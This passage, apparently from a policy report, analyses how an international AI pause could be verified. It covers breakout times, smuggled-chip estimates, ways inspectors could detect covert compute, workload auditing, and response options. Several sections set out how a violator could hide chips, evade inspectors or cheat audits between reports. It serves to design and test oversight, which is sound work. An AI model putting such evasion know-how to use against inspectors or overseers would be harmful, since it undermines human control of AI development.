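The date therefore depends too much on assumptions to use in a treaty. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it holds in every variation that starts with a window, as long as the violator's computing power keeps growing.

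### Chips built up during a pause

Some proposals would deliberately let computing power grow. Plan A would hold back methods from about 2030 while total computing power continued to rise, partly because larger models with readable reasoning may be safer than small, highly optimised ones. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the accumulated chips to dry tinder outside a city threatened by fire, because countries could turn them all to AI research if the agreement collapsed.

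Davidson calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 as in 2030, and 100 times more again by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, one that would take a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The AI Futures Project's own range for this speedup, 3.5 to 8 times per tenfold increase, gives between six days and a month for 2033.

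The estimate for 2040 is hard to believe because it extends a judgment about a tenfold change in computing power to a ten-thousandfold one. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* also objects that some experiments take a week no matter how many chips are available, so nobody could make a year of progress in a day without removing almost every such delay at once. The estimate for 2033 is less extreme, and even a month would leave governments very little time to respond.

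Banned algorithms could accumulate too. Under Plan A, companies would publish new algorithms, and an international body would decide which ones were too dangerous to use. A violator could then implement all the banned ones at once. During the 2030s, more countries and companies would also acquire enough chips to break out, so inspectors would have more potential violators to watch.

Davidson also worries that Plan A would help China catch up in chips and methods. Plan A's supplement projects that the United States' share of the world's computing power would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. In Gan's model, the closer a follower's computing power is to the leader's, the less time there is to respond to a violation.

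Davidson would instead freeze the number of chips at first and let methods improve slowly. If this turned out to be the wrong choice, governments could allow more chips later. If they let the number of chips grow first, reversing that choice would mean destroying data centres and chip factories that had become very valuable.

The AI Futures Project replies that methods, unlike chips, leak to covert projects. Its planners therefore chose to expand declared computing power and restrict methods. The organisation also wants someone to work out a version of Plan A that mainly limits chips, which it thinks could be easier to enforce. Davidson accepts that leaks are a serious drawback. He suggests better security, and methods that work only at large scale or run badly on the kinds of chips covert projects have.

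A simple calculation illustrates each side's concern. It compares a covert project using 10,000 hidden H100s with an open breakout using a declared stock that starts at 500,000. The agreement has lasted three years, and both would train a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods. Methods improve threefold a year unless the agreement freezes them, and the declared stock grows a hundredfold unless the agreement freezes it.

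| What the agreement froze | Covert training run | Open training run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods | 8 years | 58 days |
| Methods only | 8 years | 14 hours |
| Chips only | 107 days | 2 days |

The shortest times are theoretical because many training steps must happen in sequence. The table's figures for reproducing a model of this size support the AI Futures Project's view. With leaked methods, a covert project that would otherwise be hopeless takes less than four months, while an open breakout is fast regardless of what the agreement freezes.

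Davidson's case is stronger for an advance that needs far more computing power. At signing, the declared chips would take 158 years to complete a run a thousand times larger. Three years of better methods would cut that to about six years. A hundredfold increase in chips would instead cut it to 19 months, and would also allow many more experiments to run at once.

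## How much could be hidden, and how soon would it be found?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China despite American export controls. Nobody has yet had to hide chips from inspectors under an AI agreement, so this smuggling is the best available evidence on how many chips can go missing.

### Chips already unaccounted for

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the time, 660,000 was about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

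The estimate combines two methods, one of which follows chips as they leave legitimate suppliers. Court cases and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 allege that about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s, were diverted or went missing. Two cases make up 89% of the total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

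Epoch AI reduces this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then divides by the share of smuggling that investigators have discovered, which it sets at 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. For every 100,000 chips known to have arrived, the true number would be 125,000 if investigators find 80% and a million if they find 10%. This share affects the estimate more than any other input, and the 25% figure comes partly from detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

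The other method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the chips each sells in a year. For 2024, the middle of Epoch AI's ranges is about 75 sellers with 1,560 chips each, or 118,000 chips. If 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, the total for the year is 144,000.

Over both years, the two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI averages them in its simulation, which makes the combined range narrower than either original range. The narrower range is justified only if the methods' errors are independent, but some of the same cases appear in both.

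Other estimates are similar, but they share inputs. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, gave a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI took its seller numbers for that year from CNAS, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figures to get 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate of over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025, but this counts chips rather than H100-equivalents, and many of the chips are faster than an H100. It is close to Epoch AI's own chip count of 466,000.

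Public documents show only a tiny part of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had spent $1.7 million on at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. In Southeast Asian and Indian trade data, it also found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million. At the universities' price of about $30,000 a chip, the two findings add up to roughly 500 chips, or 0.1% of Epoch AI's count. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

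The US government is poorly informed too. In late November 2026, it was trying to find out whether Nvidia's latest chips had reached China. According to Voltgrid News' *Hassett on NVIDIA Chips for China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the 22nd that the government still lacked answers from Nvidia.

### What smuggling shows about an agreement

If the United States and China signed an agreement tomorrow, American officials would have no complete list of China's chips to check its declaration against. The Chinese government may not have one either, because many buyers acquired smuggled chips and had little reason to report them.

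But a state might not be able to run a secret project with 660,000 chips. Reselling restricted chips is legal inside China, so smugglers only have to deceive foreign suppliers and officials until the chips cross the border. A covert project would have to keep its chips hidden for years, in large groups supplied with power and cooling, while foreign inspectors worked in the country. Many of the smuggled chips are presumably in commercial use, and seizing them would alert every company that lost them.

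Enforcement of the export controls was also weak. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported cases, while the responsible American agency had $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls. Two governments that feared each other's AI would probably spend far more on enforcement.

A government would also have advantages that smugglers lack. It controls its own customs service and can punish people who leak information. China can make some chips at home, so no American supplier records the sale. A government could also start hiding chips before it signed an agreement.

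### How large a covert project could be

Plan A estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% range) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China prepares competently for a year before the deal and that the United States enforces Plan A's policies competently. The 1.5% of chips that Plan A expects to remain untraced is slightly above the top of this range.

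The AI Futures Project sets its deal in 2029, when it expects the world to have about 200 million H100-equivalents. The range would then be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The planners' median was 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project after the deal begins. The covert project in their scenario has about 500,000.

An early agreement would leave a violator with fewer hidden chips because the world stock is smaller today. This assumes that inspectors could find the same share of chips. With a stock of around 50 million, 0.1% to 1.4% is 50,000 to 700,000 chips.

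The planners estimate that a covert superintelligence is more than a decade away. They start from their rule that cutting computing power to a tenth makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower (3.5 to 8). They expect about half of the world's chips, or 100 million H100-equivalents, to be used for AI research in 2029. The table applies their rule to that number and compares the result with a 10²⁷ FLOP training run at 40% utilisation.

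| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world stock | Intelligence explosion slower by a factor of | Days for a 10²⁷ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 126 (29–274) | 145 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 62 (18–120) | 58 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 26 (10–44) | 19 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 16 (7–25) | 10 |

If an intelligence explosion would take a year with all 100 million chips, a covert project with 500,000 chips would need 62 years. If it would take only three months with all the chips, the covert project would need about 15 years with 500,000 chips and six and a half years with 1.5 million. At the fast end of the range, a project with 1.5 million chips would need two and a half years.

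These slowdown factors may also be too high, because no single company would have all 100 million chips. If the three-month figure is for a company with a fifth of them, a project with 500,000 hidden chips would be only 18 times slower and would take about four and a half years. The AI Futures Project's full model is more detailed than this reconstruction, but the "more than a decade" estimate depends on how fast an unrestricted explosion would be.

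The training run takes only weeks or months because it reproduces a known model. In the earlier example, an experienced team with 500,000 H100s needed nine months to match a closed model from scratch, or four if it started from an open one. The world could therefore be safe from a covert superintelligence for a decade and still have only a few months' warning of a covert copy of today's best model. Plan A can tolerate such a copy because it lets declared models keep improving, but an agreement that capped everyone well below today's frontier could not.

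The longer figure also assumes that better methods don't leak to the covert project. Even without leaks, a secret team could rediscover some of the banned methods, especially if its members had worked on them before the ban.

Stolen weights would also shorten a covert project. In the scenario, the parties quickly become confident that they can prevent theft and resume building larger models in January 2030. The AI Futures Project says the parties could stay paused longer if they lacked that confidence, but it partly relies on them eventually agreeing about whether theft is possible. It also wants better ways to limit what a covert project could gain by distilling permitted models. Many of its team members had different intuitions about covert projects, and it still describes the uncertainty as substantial.

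The hidden stock of chips must also stay small. Under Plan A, both governments supervise the chip factories, so a covert project can't keep adding chips. If a state had a secret factory, or could keep diverting a small share of new production, the slowdown would shrink every year.

### Where evidence would come from

Inspectors would have several ways to find a hidden site. The delays in this table are rough judgments.

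| Source | What it can show | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Chips are missing | 6–12 months after the first declarations |
| Inspections of declared sites | Chips have left a site | Weeks to months |
| Satellite images | New buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | Months, often before the chips arrive |
| Power and heat | A large unexplained consumer | Weeks to months after the chips start running |
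| Intelligence and whistleblowers | What a site is for | Weeks to more than a decade |

josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, distinguishes unilateral methods from bilateral ones. A government can use satellites and spies without permission, so they would keep working if the other side expelled its inspectors. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop unilateral ways to monitor AI computing power now.

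**Chip records.** Inspectors would compare what the factories made with what companies declare. The shortfall at Megaspeed was found this way, but only about two years after the company was founded. Even if the records for 50 million chips are accurate to within 2%, a million could be missing without anyone being sure. Missing chips may also have broken, so inspectors would have to see the remains.

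**Location checks.** A server in a known place could roughly locate some chips by sending each one a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 0.32 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 32 kilometres (20 miles) of the server. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that this method is feasible at a "non-trivial" cost and would produce leads for investigators. It recommends combining it with physical inspections and warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. Locating a chip to within 20 miles is enough to show that it is in Malaysia rather than China, but not whether it is in a declared data centre or a secret one across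 town. The method also can't locate a chip that stops replying.

Location checks cover few AI chips so far. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia plans to require them from foreign companies that rent out AI chips, but has given no start date. The 100,000 chips in the headline would be about 0.2% of the world's stock even if each counted as a full H100.

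**Inspections.** Visits to declared sites can confirm that the declared chips are still there. To find a secret site, inspectors need the right to visit undeclared places. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right, but none of them used it in the first 25 years. Governments may hesitate to accuse a rival without strong evidence, or fear a demand to inspect their own military bases. The accused government could also delay a visit by arguing about access.

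**Power and heat.** OpenAI's Abilene site needs 1,160 watts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about 12 megawatts, as much as many factories use. A project with 500,000 would need 580 megawatts, more than half the output of a large nuclear reactor, and one with 1.5 million would need 1.7 gigawatts. Almost all of this energy becomes heat that the site has to release. Analysts could therefore find the larger projects hard to miss and the smallest almost impossible to pick out. More efficient chips will make every project easier to hide, because the same computing power will need less electricity.

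**Satellite images.** Commercial satellites photograph nearly all of Earth's land every day, at a resolution of a few metres. A new data centre takes four months to more than a year to build, so an analyst may notice it before it starts operating. But photographs don't show what is inside a building, and a project that moves into an existing one needs much less visible construction.

**Intelligence and whistleblowers.** People can reveal what a building is for, which analysts can't learn from photographs and power readings. How soon they do so varies widely. The United States, Britain and France revealed Iran's enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow in September 2009, before it had started operating. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. An anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in 1979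 made American officials suspicious, but they had no detailed account from inside the programme until the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989, seventeen years after the signing. That treaty had no inspections, so seventeen years is probably too pessimistic an estimate for an agreement that has them.

The chance that someone reports a hidden project depends heavily on how many people work on it. If each of 500 staff independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 99% chance that at least one will. If each has a 0.1% chance, that chance falls to 39%. For a team of 160, reportedly about the size of DeepSeek's, the figures are 80% and 15%. However, staff at a guarded site would all face the same threats, so their decisions would not really be independent.

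Rewards could raise these chances. CNAS proposes a whistleblower programme for export violations modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting penalties and has helped collect at least $7 billion since 2011. A Chinese engineer in a secret laboratory would also need a safe way to leave the country with their family.

### From a suspicion to convincing evidence

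A single clue is rarely convincing evidence. Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that a country has a hidden project. They then get a warning sign, such as an unexplained power line, that would appear 60% of the time if there were a project and 10% of the time if there were not. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a project rises to

**(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24%.**

A second independent sign of the same strength raises the probability from 24% to 65%, and a third raises it to 92%. A second sign adds almost nothing if it comes from the same source as the first, as when two agencies have heard the same informant. A government that acts at 24% will usually be wrong, but waiting for 92% may mean acting too late.

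The Supermicro case shows how long it can take to get from suspicion to public allegations. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. Officials had put a hold on shipments to the suspected front company, but Epoch AI notes a long gap between the hold and the indictment that made the allegations public. Governments enforcing an agreement might act sooner than prosecutors, who need proof that will stand up in court. Those governments would still have to persuade allies, who may not have the same intelligence.

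The next calculation shows how the sources combine over time. The yearly chances that each would produce convincing evidence by itself are illustrative:

- 10% for chip records
- 15% for inspections
- 20% for satellite images
- 10% for power and heat
- 25% for intelligence and whistleblowers

If the sources are independent, the chance that all of them miss the project for a year is

**0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.75 ≈ 41%,**

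so there is a 59% chance of finding it. No single source does better than 25%. If the yearly chances stay constant, the chance of missing the project for *t* years is 0.41 to the power of *t*.

Sources can also fail together. A government might have one well-protected site, built before the agreement and staffed by people who can't leave. The records don't list its chips, nobody saw it being built, and inspectors have no reason to ask for a visit. The last column assumes a one in five chance that the violator has such a site, and that all the sources together have a 5% chance of detecting it each year.

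| Time since the project began | Chance of detection if sources are independent | With a one in five chance of joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 36% | 29% |
| 9 months | 48% | 40% |
| 1 year | 59% | 48% |
| 3 years | 93% | 77% |
| 10 years | 99.99% | 88% |

The first rows of the table matter most for a violator that needs nine months to reproduce a model. If the response takes three months, the evidence has to arrive within six, so the project succeeds about two times in three. The remaining one-in-three chance of timely detection may still be enough for deterrence, since Gan's model requires only about 32%. With joint failure, the chance in the table is 29%, which is below that threshold.

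For a project that needs a decade, having detection sources that fail independently matters more than the strength of any one source. If the sources failed independently, they would all miss the project in about one in 7,000 cases, but allowing for joint failure raises this to almost one in eight. Doubling the number of satellites would hardly help if the project is invisible to all of them. Supplementing satellites and power measurements with a source that fails for different reasons, such as rewards for defectors, would help more.

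Plan A considers it very likely that inspectors would detect a covert project the size of the one in its scenario, but it is less confident of this than that the project would progress slowly. It is much more confident about detection in 2040, because it expects reliable lie detectors and better verification technology by then. Nobody has yet shown that such lie detectors are possible, so an agreement signed in the next few years can't depend on them.

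### Checking how declared sites are used

A violator may not need a hidden site. If inspectors have located 98.5% of the world's chips, almost all the computing power is in buildings they can visit. They can count the chips there, but counting doesn't show whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a prohibited model.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes inference-only verification from training verification. Inference-only verification is meant to establish that a site runs only permitted models, which would support a complete pause in training. Training verification is more technically demanding, and would allow some training and check that it stays within agreed limits. Plan A would start with inference only and add verified training later.

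Many designs for these checks use a digital fingerprint called a hash, a short number calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the number. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching devices to every data cable between a cluster and the outside world to record hashes of everything that enters or leaves. An auditor can later demand the original data for a chosen moment, while the rest stays private if the site wishes. The site can't substitute other data because the hash would not match.

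The auditor can then rerun a sample of the recorded jobs on separate chips and see whether the permitted model gives the same answers. If 1% of the jobs break the rules, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% do, the auditor needs a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance.

Rerunning jobs only checks the work that the site has recorded. Inspectors must also make sure that the chips had no time left for unrecorded work, for instance by measuring their power use. Suppose a declared site has 500,000 H100s and inspectors can account for 90% of its capacity. The other 10% could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 58 days. If inspectors could account for 99%, the same run would take 19 months on the remaining 1%.

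Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because the model spends much of it generating answers. A site that runs only inference could produce practice attempts for a model trained elsewhere. Verifiers of inference-only sites therefore have to check what happens to the outputs as well as which model produced them.

Training is harder to check by rerunning because each step depends on the one before. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original. An auditor could instead start from saved copies of the model and repeat short segments, but the results may not match exactly because different chips can round numbers slightly differently. The auditor would then have to decide how large a difference rounding alone could explain.

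A zero-knowledge proof would avoid some of these problems. It proves mathematically that a computation followed certain rules and reveals nothing else about it. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that recent analyses consider such proofs promising but still impractical for frontier training. They add that today's rules on training compute rely on companies' own reports because there is no technical way to verify training yet.

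### How ready the technology is

The tools for checking declared sites are not ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey published by David (in Somerville) on December 1, 2026. The author is not an expert and used AI for much of the research, but the conclusion fits specialists' descriptions of their work. An agreement to pause training today would probably require shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Inspectors can confirm that a site is off much more easily than they can check what it is running, because a working data centre uses a lot of power.

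Governments would be reluctant to accept such a shutdown. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues that countries are more likely to agree to rules they can reliably verify. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that investing in verification now can change which agreements are politically possible later.

*Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. Its author had recently recommended grants to organisations working on it, and so knows the field but may be optimistic about it. The estimate seems most plausible for designs that need no new chips, such as the one in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. In that design, network taps collect the evidence, separate machines evaluate it, and neither government has to trust the other's chips. However,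 it only works if guards and inspectors control access to the site and make sure the taps are installed correctly. Fitting and guarding this equipment at dozens of giant data centres could take longer than developing it.

The field is growing, but researchers are still comparing basic approaches. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on producing trustworthy evidence about AI systems without full access to them. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) lists sessions on recomputation, physical sensors, zero-knowledge proofs and chips that protect the data they process. Lui warns against committing most of the money and political effort to inference-only verification while the alternatives are still developing.

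These systems also need to be tested by experts who are trying to defeat them. Amodo, a company developing verification technology, calls for a funded red team to do this in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The team would control its own test plan and publish its failures as well as its successes. Its results could replace some of the guesses about detection, such as how much of a site's capacity a skilled cheater can use before the monitoring equipment registers it.

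## What breakout-time limits could an agreement set and check?

An agreement has to turn the warning time it wants into limits on things inspectors can check, such as the number of chips, the size of training runs and how a company divides its computing power. The JCPOA did this by turning its one-year breakout target into limits on centrifuges and uranium. Inspectors can't measure breakout time itself, because it is an estimate of how long a project would take if someone started it.

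Negotiators can find the limits by working backwards from the shortest breakout time they can accept, which is the sum of detection time, response time and a safety margin. They then calculate the most unmonitored chips a violator could have and still need that long to break out. The previous section estimated detection times, so response time still has to be estimated.

### How long a response takes

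Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a government that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. If the explanation is unconvincing and the treaty's Executive Council calls for an inspection, the government must open the site within 24 hours. In principle, inspectors could enter a suspicious site about a week after the complaint.

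The inspection might never happen, because the Executive Council decides by consensus. Its first two members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and the draft lets a government with credible evidence act without the Council's approval, but that evidence would be weaker than what an inspection could have provided.

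The times in this table run from convincing evidence and are rough judgments.

| Response | Likely time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off declared chips remotely | Minutes to days | Doesn't reach hidden chips |
| Restarting one's own development | Hours to begin, about five months to a new model | Restarts the race |
| Cyber sabotage | Days with access already in place, otherwise months or years | The violator can repair the damage |
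| Air strikes | Days to weeks | Risk of war |
| Sanctions | Weeks to impose, years to work | Too slow for a training run |

A leader that restarts can move its chips back to training within hours, but an experienced company with a finished data centre would still need about five months to produce a new frontier model. Restarting protects the leader's position but does not stop the violator.

Sanctions work slowly and sometimes fail. The UN Security Council first sanctioned Iran over its nuclear programme in December 2006, and Iran agreed to limit the programme under the JCPOA almost nine years later. North Korea continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. Sanctions could pressure a country that refuses to register its chips, but a prohibited training run would probably finish long before they had any effect.

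Under a deterrence doctrine from 2025, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate AI. They could secretly corrupt its training runs or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. The doctrine's supporters consider sabotage relatively easy and believe the threat of it already restrains the major powers.

The nuclear record is less encouraging. The cyberweapon Stuxnet, reportedly American and Israeli, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, but the attackers had spent years preparing it. A covert AI site could be harder to reach because it might have no internet connection. Its engineers could also restart a corrupted training run from a saved copy of the model, so an attack they noticed quickly might delay them by only a few days.

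A government can carry out air strikes quickly once it has decided on them. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites nine days after Israel's first strikes. Deciding to bomb a data centre in China or the United States would be much harder, because both countries have nuclear weapons. The attacker would also need to know where the site was, and destroying it would not destroy copies of the model kept elsewhere.

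A remote switch would be the fastest response. Scher and colleagues mention several versions, including switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips and chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. Governments could also put data centres in third countries, which could seize them. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that contains Plan A, describes the resulting standoff as mutually assured compute destruction. An open breakout with a large declared fleet could exceed a low limit in hours, and no other response in the table is fast enough for that.

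Deciding to use the switch could take much longer than using it. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a missile launch, while a dangerous AI project might be apparent only to a panel of experts who disagree. Governments might also fear that a rival would use the switch for reasons other than stopping a dangerous project. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain from disabling both countries' chips.

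### From a target time to a chip limit

Suppose the parties allow 12 months for detection, three for the response and three as a safety margin. A violator must then need at least 18 months, or 548 days. Rearranging the training formula gives the largest number of unmonitored chips that an agreement can tolerate:

**maximum chips = training FLOP / (useful FLOP per chip per day × days required)**

For a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP, at 40% utilisation, this is

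**10²⁷ / (3.46×10¹⁹ × 548) ≈ 53,000 H100s.**

| Prohibited model | Maximum for 12 months' warning | For 18 months | For 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 79 | 53 | 26 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7,900 | 5,300 | 2,600 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79,000 | 53,000 | 26,000 |

The calculation leaves out lawful preparation, as the timing test requires. It also assumes training from scratch, so the ceiling would have to be lower for a violator who starts from a good open model or a stolen model.

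Even the limit of 53,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to enforce, because it is about 0.1% of the world's roughly 50 million, and that share is the low end of Plan A's range for what China could hide. If China hid 500,000, the same run would take 58 days, which would have to cover detection, response and margin.

Allowing 12 months for detection is also optimistic. At the illustrative detection rates in the previous section, inspectors would have a 59% chance of finding a covert project within a year. Reaching 90% would take about 31 months. With six more months for response and margin, the required breakout time would be about 37 months, which would lower the ceiling from 53,000 chips to 26,000. If there were a one in five chance that all the sources failed together, reaching 90% would take more than 13 years, and no practical chip limit could guarantee that much time.

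A margin of three months wouldn't cover all the likely errors either. A violator that achieved 60% utilisation would finish in 12 months instead of 18, and one that trained entirely with 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation would finish in nine. Halving the ceiling would cover either case, but not both together.

Requiring clusters to be registered can give inspectors more time without changing any of these numbers. If an agreement bans only the training run, detection time starts when the run starts. If it also bans unregistered clusters, detection time starts when the violator hides its chips, or when the agreement takes effect if it hid them earlier. Under the broader ban, a project that gathers hidden chips for a year before training would give inspectors an extra year to find it.

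### Sixteen chips and better algorithms

Scher and colleagues would require registration of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s do about 6.4×10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so reaching the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take

**10²⁴ / (6.4×10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6×10⁸ seconds, or about five years.**

Scher and colleagues get two years for the same chips because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. Their treaty counts an 8-bit operation as a full FLOP, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic would not let a developer do more training within the limit.

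Better algorithms quickly weaken this protection. The next table shows how long 16 H100s would need to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP with the methods known at signing, if training methods become three times as efficient each year.

| Age of the agreement | FLOP needed | Time at 40% utilisation, 16-bit | Time at 50%, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 10²⁴ | 5 years | 2 years |
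| 1 year | 3.3×10²³ | 20 months | 8 months |
| 2 years | 1.1×10²³ | 6.6 months | 2.7 months |
| 3 years | 3.7×10²² | 67 days | 27 days |

Even in the slower case, a violator could wait about 18 months for better methods, train for 11 months, and finish less than two and a half years after signing, rather than needing five years. After the first year, its training run would also stay below the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, so the run would no longer be the violation inspectors were looking for.

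To preserve the original five years, the parties would have to lower the cluster limit to five chips after one year and one chip after two. After three years, even one H100 would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues also conclude from the threefold rate that inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. They therefore want to ban research into more efficient training, even though they dislike restricting research.

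Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, according to a 2024 estimate. Another jump of that size would cut the five years to about eight months, possibly with no warning.

Several small clusters working together would also be much faster than one. A hundred clusters with 1,600 H100s in total could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if they could train efficiently over ordinary connections. The draft prohibits linking unregistered clusters this way and researching training methods that would make it easier. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that clusters of 1,000 chips might be difficult to find and that those below 100 could be very hard to find. The legal limit is therefore well below the cluster size they are confident inspectors could find.

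### What the proposals would limit

The draft treaty sets several limits, which cover different routes to a prohibited model:

- It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- It bans further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, because many of them have already exceeded the first limit.
- Runs above 10²² FLOP need approval in advance from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only listed methods.
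- Governments have 120 days to register all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and move them into monitored sites.

Distillation could fall outside even the approval rule, since the run in the earlier example took only about 7×10²¹ FLOP. To enforce the ban on further training, inspectors also need to know how much training each model has already had.

The limits add little time if a government breaks out openly, because one large monitored site could pass 10²⁴ FLOP within hours. Scher and colleagues consider an alternative in which governments also dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. They think breakout might then take a decade or more, but they aren't convinced this is worth losing the chips' benefits. Their draft allows the Executive Council to cap chip production so that countries can't build up large stocks before withdrawing.

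In September 2026, shortly before a planned summit between Trump and Xi, a supporter of a pause proposed making breakout time the target. Under the proposal, a skilled and well-funded team should need two to three years to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one. A model would count as dangerous if it could do all of its own research and development, or help someone carry out an attack with biological weapons.

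The proposal's three-year target includes a two-year margin for error. The minimum is one year, which should be enough for slow institutions to react. If the true breakout time is only a third of the estimate, a three-year target still leaves a year, while a one-year target leaves four months. The parties would reach the target by limiting chips and deleting models, as discussed earlier.

The author believes AI is one to two years from fully automating its own research at current rates. A freeze at today's level would therefore miss the target unless it also restricted chips. The AI Futures Project's rule is that a tenth of the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower. By this rough rule, stretching 18 months to three years would require limiting the violator to about 41% of the chips it would otherwise use, or between 28% and 46% with the project's own range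 for the rule. The limit would have to cover both declared and hidden chips, because a violator acting openly would use both.

Plan A relies on audited data centres and a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, frontier training sites would have to publish their methods, while sites that serve customers would stay private. In the scenario, this delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Inspectors must verify how capable the models are as well as where the chips are. Because the stock of declared chips keeps growing, the plan depends on each side being able to disable the other's chips.

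Some supporters would limit chips more and methods less. In an online discussion with the AI Futures Project, one commenter guessed that heavily restricting the supply of computing power would by itself add 15 to 30 years. Nobody offered a calculation for this figure. Another commenter objected that someone might discover an algorithm efficient enough to make chip limits irrelevant.

A less drastic proposal would let companies keep all their chips but change how they use them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of a company that cuts the share of its computing power used to improve AI capability from 66% to 20%. Much of the rest would go to serving customers.

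The company would log every job on its chips, including details such as who started it, which chips it used and for how long. Staff and AI systems would then classify each job. Work that improves capability at all would count as capability research, even if it also helped safety. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research, and an outside auditor would check the report. A sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project if a tenth of the computing power reported as outside capability research were misclassified, but only a 26% chance if 1% were.

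Cutting the share from 66% to 20% would slow research to 55% of its previous pace under Gan's square-root rule, or to about 40% under the AI Futures Project's rule. Progress that previously took a year would then take between 22 and 30 months.

The company could still break out quickly by returning the chips to research within hours. If it had a million H100s, it could secretly redirect 46% of them and complete 2.2×10²⁶ FLOP in the two weeks between reports. Dean and Larsen think that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. For this company, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could do about 7.6×10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Auditing with that error could check a slowdown, but it couldn't rule out a secret frontier run.

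Finke assumes a limit on training compute like Scher and colleagues' and focuses on how the agreement should end. The agreement would run for five years, with a possible two-year extension, and a country could leave after four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it. The notice period matches the four-month building record, so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement started catching up.

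| Proposal | Main limit | Time it buys | What inspectors must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP per run; unregistered clusters of at most 16 H100-equivalents | Two to five years for one small cluster at signing; hours against an open breakout | Clusters, training runs and research |
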